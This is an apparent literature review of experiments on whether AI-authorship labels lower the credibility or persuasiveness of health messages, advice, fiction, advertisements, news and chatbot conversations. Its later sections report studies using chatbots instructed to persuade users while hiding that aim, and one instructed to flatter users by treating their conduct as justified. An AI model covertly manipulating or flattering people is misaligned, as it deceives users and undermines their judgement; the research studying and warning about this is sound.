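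Average ratings hardly differed between the groups with and without the note. The largest difference was in trustworthiness, which averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it (p = 0.061). König and colleagues conclude that people did not devalue the text even if they recognised the note, but their figures do not settle this. If the note affected only the 35% who could name AI as the author, the overall difference of 0.17 points would mean a drop of about half a point among them. Given the margin of error, that drop could be between zero and about one point. This estimate does not appear in the paper.

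The researchers compared people who had noticed a source with people who had missed it. They found no significant difference in trustworthiness, but those who noticed were less willing to share the information (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). Neither result isolates the effect of the note, because the people who noticed it differed from the others in education and knowledge. Educated readers, for example, might be more reluctant to share nutrition advice from anyone.

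The note was even less visible once people passed the information on. The researchers asked participants to retell the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend. Of the 569 who did, only 17 mentioned AI, although about half of all participants had never seen the note. Two of the 17 wrote that they would not pass on information from AI.

Other studies found clearer effects partly because they focused on readers who had registered the label. Karinshak and colleagues removed 120 people who could not name the source, and Beckmann and colleagues removed 130. Landrum and colleagues ended the survey for anyone who failed a question asking about the source. Because of these exclusions, the results poorly predict how a small note on a leaflet would affect its average rating.

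Inattention does not explain every null result, however. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* reports a randomised trial with young people in which labels on AI-generated adverts had no significant effect on any of five measures of perceived effectiveness. The results were similar when the researchers limited the analysis to the 462 participants (75%) who passed a check on the label. Young people helped design the adverts, which may have made them better than an unassisted model's, but better adverts would not by themselves make participants indifferent to a label.

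### The source and the message

In some experiments, the label affected opinions of the author more than of the message. Chang and colleagues told smokers, in large bold type, that an anti-smoking campaign came from "artificial intelligence" or from "a coalition of leading smoking cessation experts and creative writers". ChatGPT had written all the messages, some sombre and others humorous. Participants considered the AI source less credible (5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.85), but the label did not significantly affect how effective they found the message or how much they thought smoking endangered their own health.

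The label also did not make readers argue against the message more or feel more strongly that it threatened their freedom to choose, as it should have if they took the label as a sign of manipulation. The campaign's purpose was obvious with or without the label. Chang and colleagues did not measure attitudes to AI, so the averages could have hidden a reaction among sceptics.

Two of the null results deserve caution. Ratings of the message's effectiveness differed between the labels by about 0.18 standard deviations, calculated from the published test (p = 0.085). Karinshak and colleagues found a similar difference in argument strength, about 0.21 standard deviations between the AI and CDC labels, which was significant because their sample was larger. The anti-smoking messages also did not raise intentions to quit significantly above those of people who had read an essay on tobacco plants,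 so there was no clear effect for an AI label to weaken.

Landrum and colleagues varied both the source of the advice and whether it matched common expectations. For example, the source told a patient with chest discomfort either to seek emergency care or to treat acid reflux. Participants rated expected advice 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and unexpected advice 3.12, a difference about as large as that between the human nurse and the AI sources. When participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice, whether it was expected mattered more than who gave it. Expected advice scored 0.28 points higher than unexpected advice on a four-point scale, while the human nurse's advice scored about 0.15 points higher than the AI sources' advice.

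*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes research by Ji and Zhang on messages that correct false health claims. An AI label made the corrections less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

In Karinshak and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of the argument, but participants' attitudes toward vaccination after reading were similar whichever label they had seen. The researchers had not asked about those attitudes beforehand, so they could not measure how much they had changed. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment on public policy that did measure attitude change and found that labels made no significant difference to it.

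## Labelled advice, advertising and other writing

Outside health communication, researchers have more often tested whether people's opinions of AI change how they respond to a label. In experiments on advertising, short fiction and trust in people who use AI, participants who viewed AI or technology favourably reacted less badly when they learned that AI was involved. Two experiments on relationship advice included a standard attitude scale, but the published paper does not report whether attitudes changed responses to the label.

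### Relationship advice

Advice resembles persuasion because its writer wants to influence what someone does. Festor and colleagues used texts that advised a friend facing a possible break-up. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be to receive each text, which the researchers call overall quality. They also rated whether the author seemed to show three kinds of empathy: cognitive (detecting the friend's emotional state), emotional (experiencing similar emotions or situations) and motivational (being motivated to engage with the friend).

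The researchers expected the AI label to lower quality ratings whether GPT-4 or a human had written the advice. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effects, and the actual source mattered much more. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 for quality and the human advice 3.58, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. GPT-4 also scored higher for cognitive and motivational empathy, but emotional empathy did not differ significantly.

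Many participants in the first experiment did not recall the label, so the researchers made it more prominent in a second experiment with 500 people. Every page repeated who had supposedly written the advice, next to an icon of a person or a robot. The share of people excluded for failing the recall check fell from 31% to 17%. GPT-4's lead in quality was slightly larger this time, at 0.53 standard deviations, but the label had clearer effects too. The table gives the difference between the average ratings under the AI and human labels.

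| Rating | Human advice, first experiment | GPT-4's advice, first experiment | Human advice, second experiment | GPT-4's advice, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Cognitive empathy | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Emotional empathy | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Motivational empathy | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.18 |

All sixteen differences are negative, but they are not independent, because the same people gave all four ratings. Festor and colleagues call the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text limited, which depends partly on their strict significance threshold of 0.01. In the second experiment, the label's effects on quality and emotional empathy were significant at that threshold (both p = 0.002), while those on motivational empathy (p = 0.012) and cognitive empathy (p = 0.04) were not. All four would have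 been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

The penalty was too small to cancel GPT-4's advantage. In the second experiment, when the source was correctly labelled, GPT-4's advice scored 3.95 for quality and the human advice scored 3.67.

The emotional empathy result is harder to interpret as a judgement of the text, because participants rated a statement about the author. Someone who believes that software has no feelings should disagree that an AI author seems to experience similar emotions, however good the advice is. Yet the average rating under the AI label was 3.08, just above the midpoint of the scale.

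### Attitude scores in the advice experiments

In both experiments, people who scored higher on the AIAS-4, the four-statement attitude scale, gave higher ratings for quality and all three kinds of empathy (p < 0.01 in each case). The paper describes the influence of attitudes as modest but gives no coefficients. With samples of this size, a correlation of only about 0.10 to 0.12 between people's attitudes and their average ratings would reach that level of significance.

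The reported links cover all the texts and labels together, so they do not show that people who like AI respond better to AI-written advice. Such people may have rated everything higher. Humans wrote about half of the texts, and 245 of the 500 participants in the second experiment believed that humans had written all of them.

The wording of the questions could also have produced a link. All four AIAS-4 statements are favourable to AI, and all four rating statements were favourable to the advice or its author, so a person who tends to agree with any statement would score high on both. Participants also completed the AIAS-4 after rating the advice, so those who had just read five good texts with an AI label may have become more favourable to AI.

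The researchers aimed, among other things, to find out how attitudes influence ratings given what people believe about authorship, but they report using attitude only as a covariate, without its interaction with the label. They note that the main results stayed the same after this adjustment, so differences in attitude did not explain the average effect of the label. But the label could still have had a large effect on people who are sceptical of AI and no effect on those who like it.

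The data are public, so other researchers could run the missing test, but it would be imprecise. In the second experiment, the label lowered quality ratings by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.10 (calculated from the published test). If a researcher split the sample into a half more favourable to AI and a half less favourable, the difference between their label effects would have a standard error of about 0.19. That difference would need to be nearly 0.4 points, more than the average penalty, to be statistically significant.

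### Short fiction

Todasco and Cesare did test the interaction, but with short stories, which are not persuasive content and serve here only as a comparison. Willingness to recommend a story rose more steeply with positive opinions of AI when the author line named Claude than when it named a human writer.

Average willingness to recommend a story was 3.98 out of 7 when the label named Claude and 4.31 when it named a human. The paper does not estimate how this gap varied with readers' views of AI, but its published averages and slopes allow a rough calculation. Someone one standard deviation less positive about AI than average would score an AI-labelled story about 1.1 points below a human-labelled one. Someone one standard deviation more positive would score it about 0.4 points above, although Todasco and Cesare describe the gap among such readers as having disappeared.

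Positive attitudes toward AI went with stronger recommendations for AI-labelled stories, according to the paper's abstract. People who like AI may have been somewhat more generous to human-labelled stories too. The slope for those stories was 0.39, about two standard errors above zero on a rough calculation, so the abstract's claim that there was no such relationship for them is too strong.

The interaction also warrants some caution. Todasco and Cesare measured positivity toward AI with a single question, and the interaction was not one of their three main hypotheses. They report it for willingness to recommend but not for enjoyment, creativity or originality. An AI enthusiast might recommend an AI-written story as a curiosity without thinking it better than a human one.

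The experiment was also too small to rule out an average penalty. On an index combining all four ratings, stories scored 4.52 with the AI label and 4.72 with the human label, a drop of about 4%. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, found a similar penalty across 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it, by an average of 6.2% according to the business school Michigan Ross. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, a drop of that size would be about 0.3 points, well within the margin of error.

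A difference of a few per cent can matter when texts compete. Li and colleagues studied essays and stories written with ChatGPT's help and found that disclosure could significantly reduce the share of AI-drafted pieces among the top-ranked ones. An editor choosing three submissions from fifty might reject a piece over a difference that would hardly affect someone reading only one text.

### Trust in people who disclose using AI

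In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested whether people who admit to using AI are trusted less. They ran thirteen experiments about supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creative workers and investment funds, and in all of them participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on research with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more softly, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. It fell further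 when someone else exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann then pooled their experiments in a meta-analysis. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people with favourable attitudes to technology and those who considered AI accurate. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who were very familiar with AI and used it often.

In a study of political discussions in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that opinions of technology in daily life did not change the penalty for AI. The two studies differ too much, including in country, task and sample size, to show which attitude matters more. In both, people with favourable attitudes still reacted somewhat negatively to AI on average. Schilke and Reimann also report that the loss of trust went beyond algorithm aversion. Someone can be confident that AI writes good cover letters and still trust an applicant less for using it.

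Trust in a sender is different from a rating of the message. The students who learned about AI grading had no persuasive text to judge, and an employer may find a cover letter excellent while doubting the person who sent it. The smokers in Chang and colleagues' experiment similarly distinguished the source from the message. Loss of trust matters more directly when the sender's word is the main reason to believe the message, as with a charity's description of how it spends donations.

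### Advertisements

Advertising is a closer test, because the content is openly persuasive and researchers have measured attitudes to AI as a moderator. Bui (2025), in *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, used ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion to create an advertisement for running shoes from an invented brand, SwiftStride. Bui generated three photographs and used the one that 15 marketing students rated most natural and attractive. In the main experiment, Bui analysed responses from 358 people, who saw the advertisement either with or without a disclosure that it was made with AI.

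Disclosure made people find the advertisement less worthwhile or useful and reduced their intention to buy the shoes. Both reductions were smaller among people with more favourable attitudes to AI. Bui attributed part of the effect to the advertisement's lower credibility.

Participants answered the attitude questions before they saw the advertisement, so it could not have changed their answers. This avoids a weakness of the advice experiments, but the questions may have made people think about AI even when the advertisement did not mention it. On a check of awareness of the AI source, people who had seen no disclosure still averaged 3.65, compared with 5.61 among those who had seen one. Some of them may have suspected AI, which would make the disclosure's effect look smaller than it was. Participants who had just said that they disliked AI may also have marked down an AI-made advertisement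 to be consistent, which would exaggerate the role of attitudes.

*Made with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports an experiment with Instagram advertisements in which 161 people saw a disclosure about the image, a disclosure about the text, or none. Disclosure lowered people's opinion of the advertisement in general, but their opinion of the brand only if they were strongly averse to AI. It made no difference whether AI had produced the image or the text. If the three groups were of similar size, each had only about 54 people, too few to estimate precisely how the effect varied with aversion.

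The reasons for these reactions are less clear. People who saw the disclosure suspected less manipulation than those who did not, which is the opposite of what persuasion knowledge theory would suggest. They may have given the advertiser credit for openness while still liking the advertisement less. The disclosure also did not affect the source's credibility, whereas Bui found that the advertisement's credibility was part of the explanation.

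Evidence from outside academic journals is mixed. In NIM's *Transparency without trust*, a study by a German market research institute, people rated the same advertisement as less natural and less useful when its label named AI instead of a human. Participants who already viewed AI positively were more open to AI-generated advertisements. This could mean the label affected them less, or only that they rated AI-labelled advertisements higher than others did. In *Revealing the Machine Behind the Message*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Dildey (2025) found that neither the disclosure nor its interaction with general attitudes to AI had a significant effect. With 138 participants and three versions of a shampoo advertisement, the thesis could easily have missed a moderate interaction, so it is weak evidence that attitudes do not matter.

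Other beliefs about AI may predict reactions better than a general attitude does. In a study of charity advertisements, Baek et al. (2024) examined how human-like people consider AI to be. That belief may matter more when an advertisement appeals to compassion than when it sells a product. Disclosure wording can matter too. In *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, people thought better of advertisements whose disclosures were clear about AI's role, because they found the production process more credible. When a label reads only "made with AI", readers have to guess how much AI did, and their guesses may depend on how sceptical or enthusiastic they already are about AI.

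Industry reports disagree about whether AI labels make advertisements less effective. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes an analysis of eight studies, including data from Meta, in which disclosure reduced click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker for advertisements that emphasised a brand's machine-driven efficiency. TV Technology's *Study* reports that, among 900 American respondents, none of four ways of labelling AI-made video advertisements lowered any performance measure, although the labels made people more aware of AI's role. The researchers attributed this to the quality of the advertisements. If they are right, labels could harm the performance of poor AI-made advertisements more than good ones, whatever the audience thinks of AI.

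### Meta-analyses of news

News articles inform more than they persuade, but researchers have run enough experiments on them to combine the results. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024), reviewed 30 experiments and found that machine authorship had a small negative effect on credibility. Kim, Lee and Park (2026), in the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, pooled 41 results from 31 studies and found that both the source and the message were seen as slightly less credible when the label named AI instead of a human.

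Kim and colleagues tested whether the penalty for an AI label depended on how much the topic involved values, how participants thought about the source, or who had actually written the article. Only actual authorship made a significant difference, with a larger penalty for articles by people than for articles by AI. A false AI label on a journalist's work may therefore reduce credibility more than a true label on an AI-written article.

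Festor and colleagues found a similar pattern for quality in their second experiment, where the AI label lowered ratings of human advice by 0.39 points and ratings of GPT-4's advice by 0.18. The pattern was reversed in their first experiment, and the difference between the label's effects on human and GPT-4 advice was not significant in either. Kim and colleagues did not test general attitudes toward AI as a moderator, so their analysis cannot show whether sceptics account for most of the penalty.

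### Comparing the tests of attitude

The main experiments differ in what participants judged, how researchers measured attitudes, and what they compared the AI label with.

| Study | Content | Attitude measure | Labels | Main effect of naming AI | Interaction with attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Relationship advice | AIAS-4, after the ratings | AI, human or none | None significant | Not reported |
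| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Relationship advice | AIAS-4, after the ratings | AI or human | Lower quality and emotional empathy | Not reported |
| Todasco and Cesare | Short stories | One question about AI | Claude, human or none | None significant | Attitude predicted recommendations more strongly when Claude was named |
| *The transparency dilemma* | Work by people and organisations | Attitudes to technology | Disclosure or none | Lower trust in the user of AI | Smaller loss among favourable people |
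| Bui | Shoe advertisement | Four questions about AI, before the advertisement | Disclosure or none | Lower value and intention to buy | Smaller losses among favourable people |
| *Made with Artificial Intelligence* | Instagram advertisements | Aversion to AI | Disclosure about image, about text, or none | Lower opinion of the advertisement | Lower opinion of the brand only among averse people |

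In every interaction in the table, people with more favourable views of AI react better to its involvement, as one would expect. Most of the interactions concern a decision or judgement that goes beyond the text, such as whether to recommend a story, buy a product or trust a person. Opinions of AI could influence such choices and judgements without changing how convincing someone finds an argument. The exception is the perceived value of Bui's advertisement, which is closer to the ratings that health researchers collect.

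The advertising experiments in Bui and *Made with Artificial Intelligence* also lacked a label naming a human author. Lim and Schmälzle's anti-vaping results suggested that people who dislike AI may be warier of labels in general, and an advertisement marked "made by a human designer" would help to test this. Todasco and Cesare did include a human label and still found an interaction, so their result is more informative on this point, despite the fictional content.

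Selective publication could also make the link look more consistent than it is. A finding that attitudes change a label's effect is easier to present as a contribution than a null result, and the only null result among these advertising tests comes from a student thesis. Bui's experiment and the Instagram study each tested a single product category or platform with at most a few hundred people, so a large preregistered replication with both human and AI labels could considerably change the conclusion.

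## Does it change minds? Experiments that measure persuasion

A message may still persuade readers who rate it lower because AI wrote it, if it gives them a fact or argument they had not considered. For example, one message that researchers have used argues against importing drugs and states that 72% of active pharmaceutical ingredients come from abroad. Someone who dislikes AI might rate the message lower but still find that figure worrying and become more opposed to imports.

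Some of the average shift in people's answers after a message may have nothing to do with the argument, because people answer differently the second time or guess what the researchers hope to see. But if the researchers assign labels at random, these effects should be about equal in every group, so any difference between the groups' shifts can be attributed to the label.

### Written messages with and without a label

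Gallegos and colleagues used this design in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026. They measured attitudes because earlier research had found that people's ratings of political content do not always match how persuasive it is.

In July 2024, researchers asked 1,601 Americans how much they agreed with one of four policy proposals, such as having colleges pay athletes salaries. They chose topics on which few people hold firm views, to leave room for persuasion. Everyone assigned the same topic then read the same short argument, which the language model GPT-4o had written and the researchers had checked for errors. One group was told that the argument came from an "expert AI model", another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author.

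| Label | Rise in support | Judged accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

All these figures are on scales from 0 to 100, and none of the differences between labels is statistically significant. After adjusting for subject and initial support, the researchers estimated that the AI label produced 1.04 points less change than the human label (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than no label (−1.73 to 1.96). The AI label could therefore still reduce the message's effect by up to about a quarter compared with the human expert label, but by less than a fifth compared with no label. Gallegos and colleagues consider the second comparison more relevant to policy, because most proposed laws would leave human writing unlabeled.

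Excluding people who did not believe the label widened the gap between the AI and human labels to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). This removed 57 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group, which makes the comparison less reliable. The word "expert" may also have given the AI more authority than a plain label would have.

When the researchers raised the possibility of AI authorship, 31% of the unlabelled group thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Bai and colleagues found far less suspicion of AI in late 2022, but they offered a longer list of possible authors, which drew less attention to AI.

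The experiment does not show whether people who dislike AI react differently to the label. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers write that they did not consider acceptance of or aversion to AI, which "may be an important moderating factor". The journal version omits this sentence, but the researchers tested the same five characteristics in both versions: party, knowledge of the subject, experience with AI, education and age. Experience with AI made no significant difference, although it varied widely among participants: 39% used chatbots at least weekly and 19% never used them.

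Age was the exception, with support among older participants rising about 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one (p = 0.044 after correction for multiple tests). Older people may give more weight to a human expert. Dislike of AI does not obviously explain the difference, because younger Americans were the more negative group in most of the 2026 polls.

A larger British experiment found that labeling an article as AI-generated lowered readers' ratings of it but not their support for the policy it covered. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel that recruits people at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article, styled as a BBC web page, about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. About half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated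 the report.

The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001) and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale (p < 0.01). Support for the policy was only 0.02 points lower on a five-point scale (p = 0.616). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, is about −0.11 to 0.06, so any drop in support was probably smaller than the drop in perceived accuracy.

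Wang and colleagues asked about support only after people had read the article, so it is unknown whether the article persuaded anyone. The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled groups is still fair. Half of the participants read a balanced version that also gave arguments against the policy. If neither version changed opinions, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce. The researchers suggest that support for such a policy reflects stable political views, which one article is unlikely to change.

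Wang and colleagues also gave a random half of the participants a short introduction to generative AI before the article. This reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, from roughly −0.24 to −0.08. They take this as a sign that part of the effect comes from unfamiliarity with AI, not from a firm belief that AI writing is inaccurate. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were unsure. A lower rating may therefore be weak evidence of a reader's general attitude toward AI, which the researchers did not measure.

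Labels have clearer effects on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the main claims of posts with AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Authorship matters more here because a photograph can be evidence that an event took place, but not if AI made it. A statistic about college sports income is equally true or false whoever wrote it.

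### Labels on chatbots

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) used an equivalence test to check whether a null result could be due to a small sample. In July 2026 they had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. They chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had changed many people's opinions.

The chatbot had the same instructions in every conversation, and only the information on the survey page differed. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a permanent banner saying they were talking to AI. A third was also told that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion, and saw its instructions, including one to hide this aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when people were also told the chatbot's aim.

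For an equivalence test, researchers decide before the data come in what the smallest difference that matters would be. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set it at 3.7 points in either direction, about 0.15 standard deviations. They then ran one test to rule out a reduction of at least 3.7 points and another to rule out an increase of at least that size. Researchers treat the conditions as equivalent if both tests succeed at the 5% level, which is the same as the 90% confidence interval lying entirely within these limits.

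Adjusted for people's starting positions, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label therefore passed the test. Even at the lower end of the interval, it would have removed less than a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

The results of Gallegos and colleagues would also pass this test. Their published standard errors give 90% intervals of about −2.6 to 0.5 points for the AI label compared with the human label, and −1.4 to 1.7 points compared with no label. But they did not set the test's limits in advance, and a limit of 3.7 points is a generous definition of "no difference" because it is more than a third of the average shift they measured.

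The AI label added almost no new information. In the group without a label, 98% knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label that they had never seen. Anyone inclined to discount an argument because it came from AI could therefore do so in all three groups. The experiment shows that a redundant label does not make a chatbot less persuasive, but it cannot show whether people would find the same arguments more convincing from a human. Participants were asked how warmly they felt toward this chatbot and whether they felt manipulated, but not about their general attitude toward AI.

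Knowing the chatbot's intent made people more resistant, as persuasion-knowledge theory would predict. Compared with the group that saw only the AI label, they silently argued against its points more and rated it more manipulative and about five points colder out of 100. They were not significantly angrier. They disagreed explicitly in 15.5% of their conversations, for example by writing "not convinced", compared with 7.5% in the label-only group.

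Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the disclosure caused the resistance. Some people may have reacted more to the order to conceal the persuasion attempt than to the attempt itself. Even with this disclosure, half of the chatbot's effect remained.

### Warnings about bias, persuasion and flattery

In three other studies from 2026, researchers gave people reasons to doubt a chatbot and measured how much these people trusted the chatbot, or AI in general, and how much the chatbot influenced them.

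*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 participants. Orchinik and Rand told Americans that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their position.

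In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to correct the misconception, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. A stronger version also linked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to that party.

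In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 participants discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

| Study | Warning | Influence of the chatbot | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
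| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Attitude change 48% smaller | In generative AI: 0.83 points lower out of 100, not significant |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party (stronger version) | Attitude change 28% smaller | In AI chatbots generally: 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may flatter you | No significant change | In this chatbot: 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations lower |

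In the two political studies, warnings greatly weakened persuasion but hardly changed general trust in AI. People can apparently become wary of one conversation without thinking much worse of AI in general. Orchinik and Rand's 95% confidence interval extends to a fall of 2.35 points, so they cannot rule out a small loss of trust.

The 48% reduction in attitude change was only about two points on a 100-point scale when the results were pooled in points instead of percentages. In the second experiment, the effect of a general warning narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), while the effect of a warning that also revealed which side the chatbot would take was just significant (p = 0.046). The two warnings did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the resistance may therefore come from realising that a chatbot can have an agenda, and knowing what the agenda is may add little.

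DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that the kind of bias a warning describes matters. One group read a general message that AI has biases its developers try to correct, with no mention of a party. Both versions of the partisan warning weakened persuasion significantly more than this general message did. Without any message, ChatGPT reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 after the stronger partisan warning. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more in the conversation, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

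The flattery study is less conclusive than its title suggests. The warnings lowered participants' belief that they had been in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. These estimates were not statistically significant, but they are close to the significant drop of 0.11 in trust in the chatbot's performance. The researchers had also decided in advance to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The confidence intervals extended to 0.19 and 0.20, so by that standard the result is inconclusive.

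The evidence of no effect is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the more detailed warning, but not the shorter one, met that standard. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured these outcomes only after the conversation. A basic banner labeling the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on perceptions or influence, in line with the British experiment.

Flattery may be harder to resist than an argument. A person who knows that a chatbot will defend rent control can look for flaws in its case. A warning that the chatbot may wrongly agree with them may help less, because they still have to decide that their own account of events is wrong, and they believed it before the conversation began.

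### When people think they are talking to a human

To test whether AI authorship itself weakens an argument, researchers need some participants to believe a human is making it. Two research teams have done this with chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, and their results conflict.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI, and others were told it was an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two descriptions. The result also held for participants who did not suspect that the "expert" was an AI.

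The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two statistical models predict the data, and this one seems to make the case almost certain. But the model that it counts against includes six separate effects, among them the introduction, the chatbot's conversational style and their combinations with the type of belief. If each effect contributed equally and independently, the evidence against any one of them would be about 9 to 1, since nine multiplied by itself six times is about 531,000. That is good evidence, though much less overwhelming. (This calculation does not appear in the paper.)

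Boissin and colleagues conclude that the chatbot persuades through facts and evidence, not through any special attitude people have toward AI. This is plausible given the accuracy of such chatbots. In an earlier study of conspiracy beliefs, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims by a similar model as true. But people who trust AI and people who distrust it could still react in opposite ways that cancel out in the average.

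*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find that people were persuaded less, on average, when they thought they were talking to an AI. The 554 participants, from the US and the UK, had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The difference was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2). The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies in both groups.

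Part of this gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human, but had no reason to exclude anyone comparable from the AI group. The published tests imply final groups of 182 and 185 people. Including the 87 would reduce the gap to about 4 points if they had lost as much confidence as the AI group, and to less than 2 if they had not changed their minds at all. Either way, some difference would probably remain, but it might no longer be significant.

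The two studies differ in other ways too. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI on health matters, and that opinion of chatbots has worsened since the earlier experiment. They also expected the AI to seem more neutral than a human, but participants considered it less neutral. In both of their groups, a second model rewrote the replies to sound more human and less polite, and people may have found that style more jarring from an AI.

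### Trust in AI and the amount of persuasion

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that opinions of AI affect persuasion. The researchers analysed data from 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

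The arguments reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The reduction in the first experiment had not declined significantly after two months. The researchers tested whether the effect varied with eleven personal characteristics, including age, education, politics and use of generative AI. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference, and the effect was larger among more trusting people. Familiarity with AI and frequency of use did not consistently matter, which is another reason not to treat use as a measure of attitude.

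People with minimal trust in AI still changed their minds. In a later analysis, Costello and colleagues used a machine-learning method to estimate the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics. For those with minimal trust, estimates ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8. The average effect across the two experiments, weighted by the number of participants, was about 14 points, so the effect on distrustful people was roughly 70% as large. Nieman Lab's coverage of the study included the quotation "It still works even for people who strongly distrust AI", which is accurate but omits that the effect was smaller for them.

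This does not prove that distrust of AI caused the difference. People who distrust AI may be harder to persuade whoever is talking to them, and the results for trust in institutions suggest this. The researchers included both kinds of trust in the same analysis, but measured trust in institutions only in the second experiment. Every participant also knew that the chatbot was AI, so the researchers had no comparison group of people with little trust in AI who heard the same arguments from an apparent human.

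Boissin and colleagues had such a group, but they do not report whether trust in AI changed the effect of the introduction. In Ballot and colleagues' AI group, people who agreed more with statements such as "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs" also tended to change their minds more (a rank correlation of 0.33). That is a much stronger link than the 0.064 between views of ChatGPT and blind ratings in the vaccine study. But Ballot and colleagues measured trust after the conversation, which may itself have changed people's trust in AI.

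DiGiuseppe and Robison measured trust in AI beforehand and found no evidence that it changed the effect of their warnings. That leaves open whether ChatGPT was more persuasive to people who trusted AI more. Orchinik and Rand also asked about trust before the conversation, but report it only as something the warning might change. They cite Costello and colleagues and a 2025 study of voters by Lin and colleagues as evidence that AI is less persuasive to people who distrust it.

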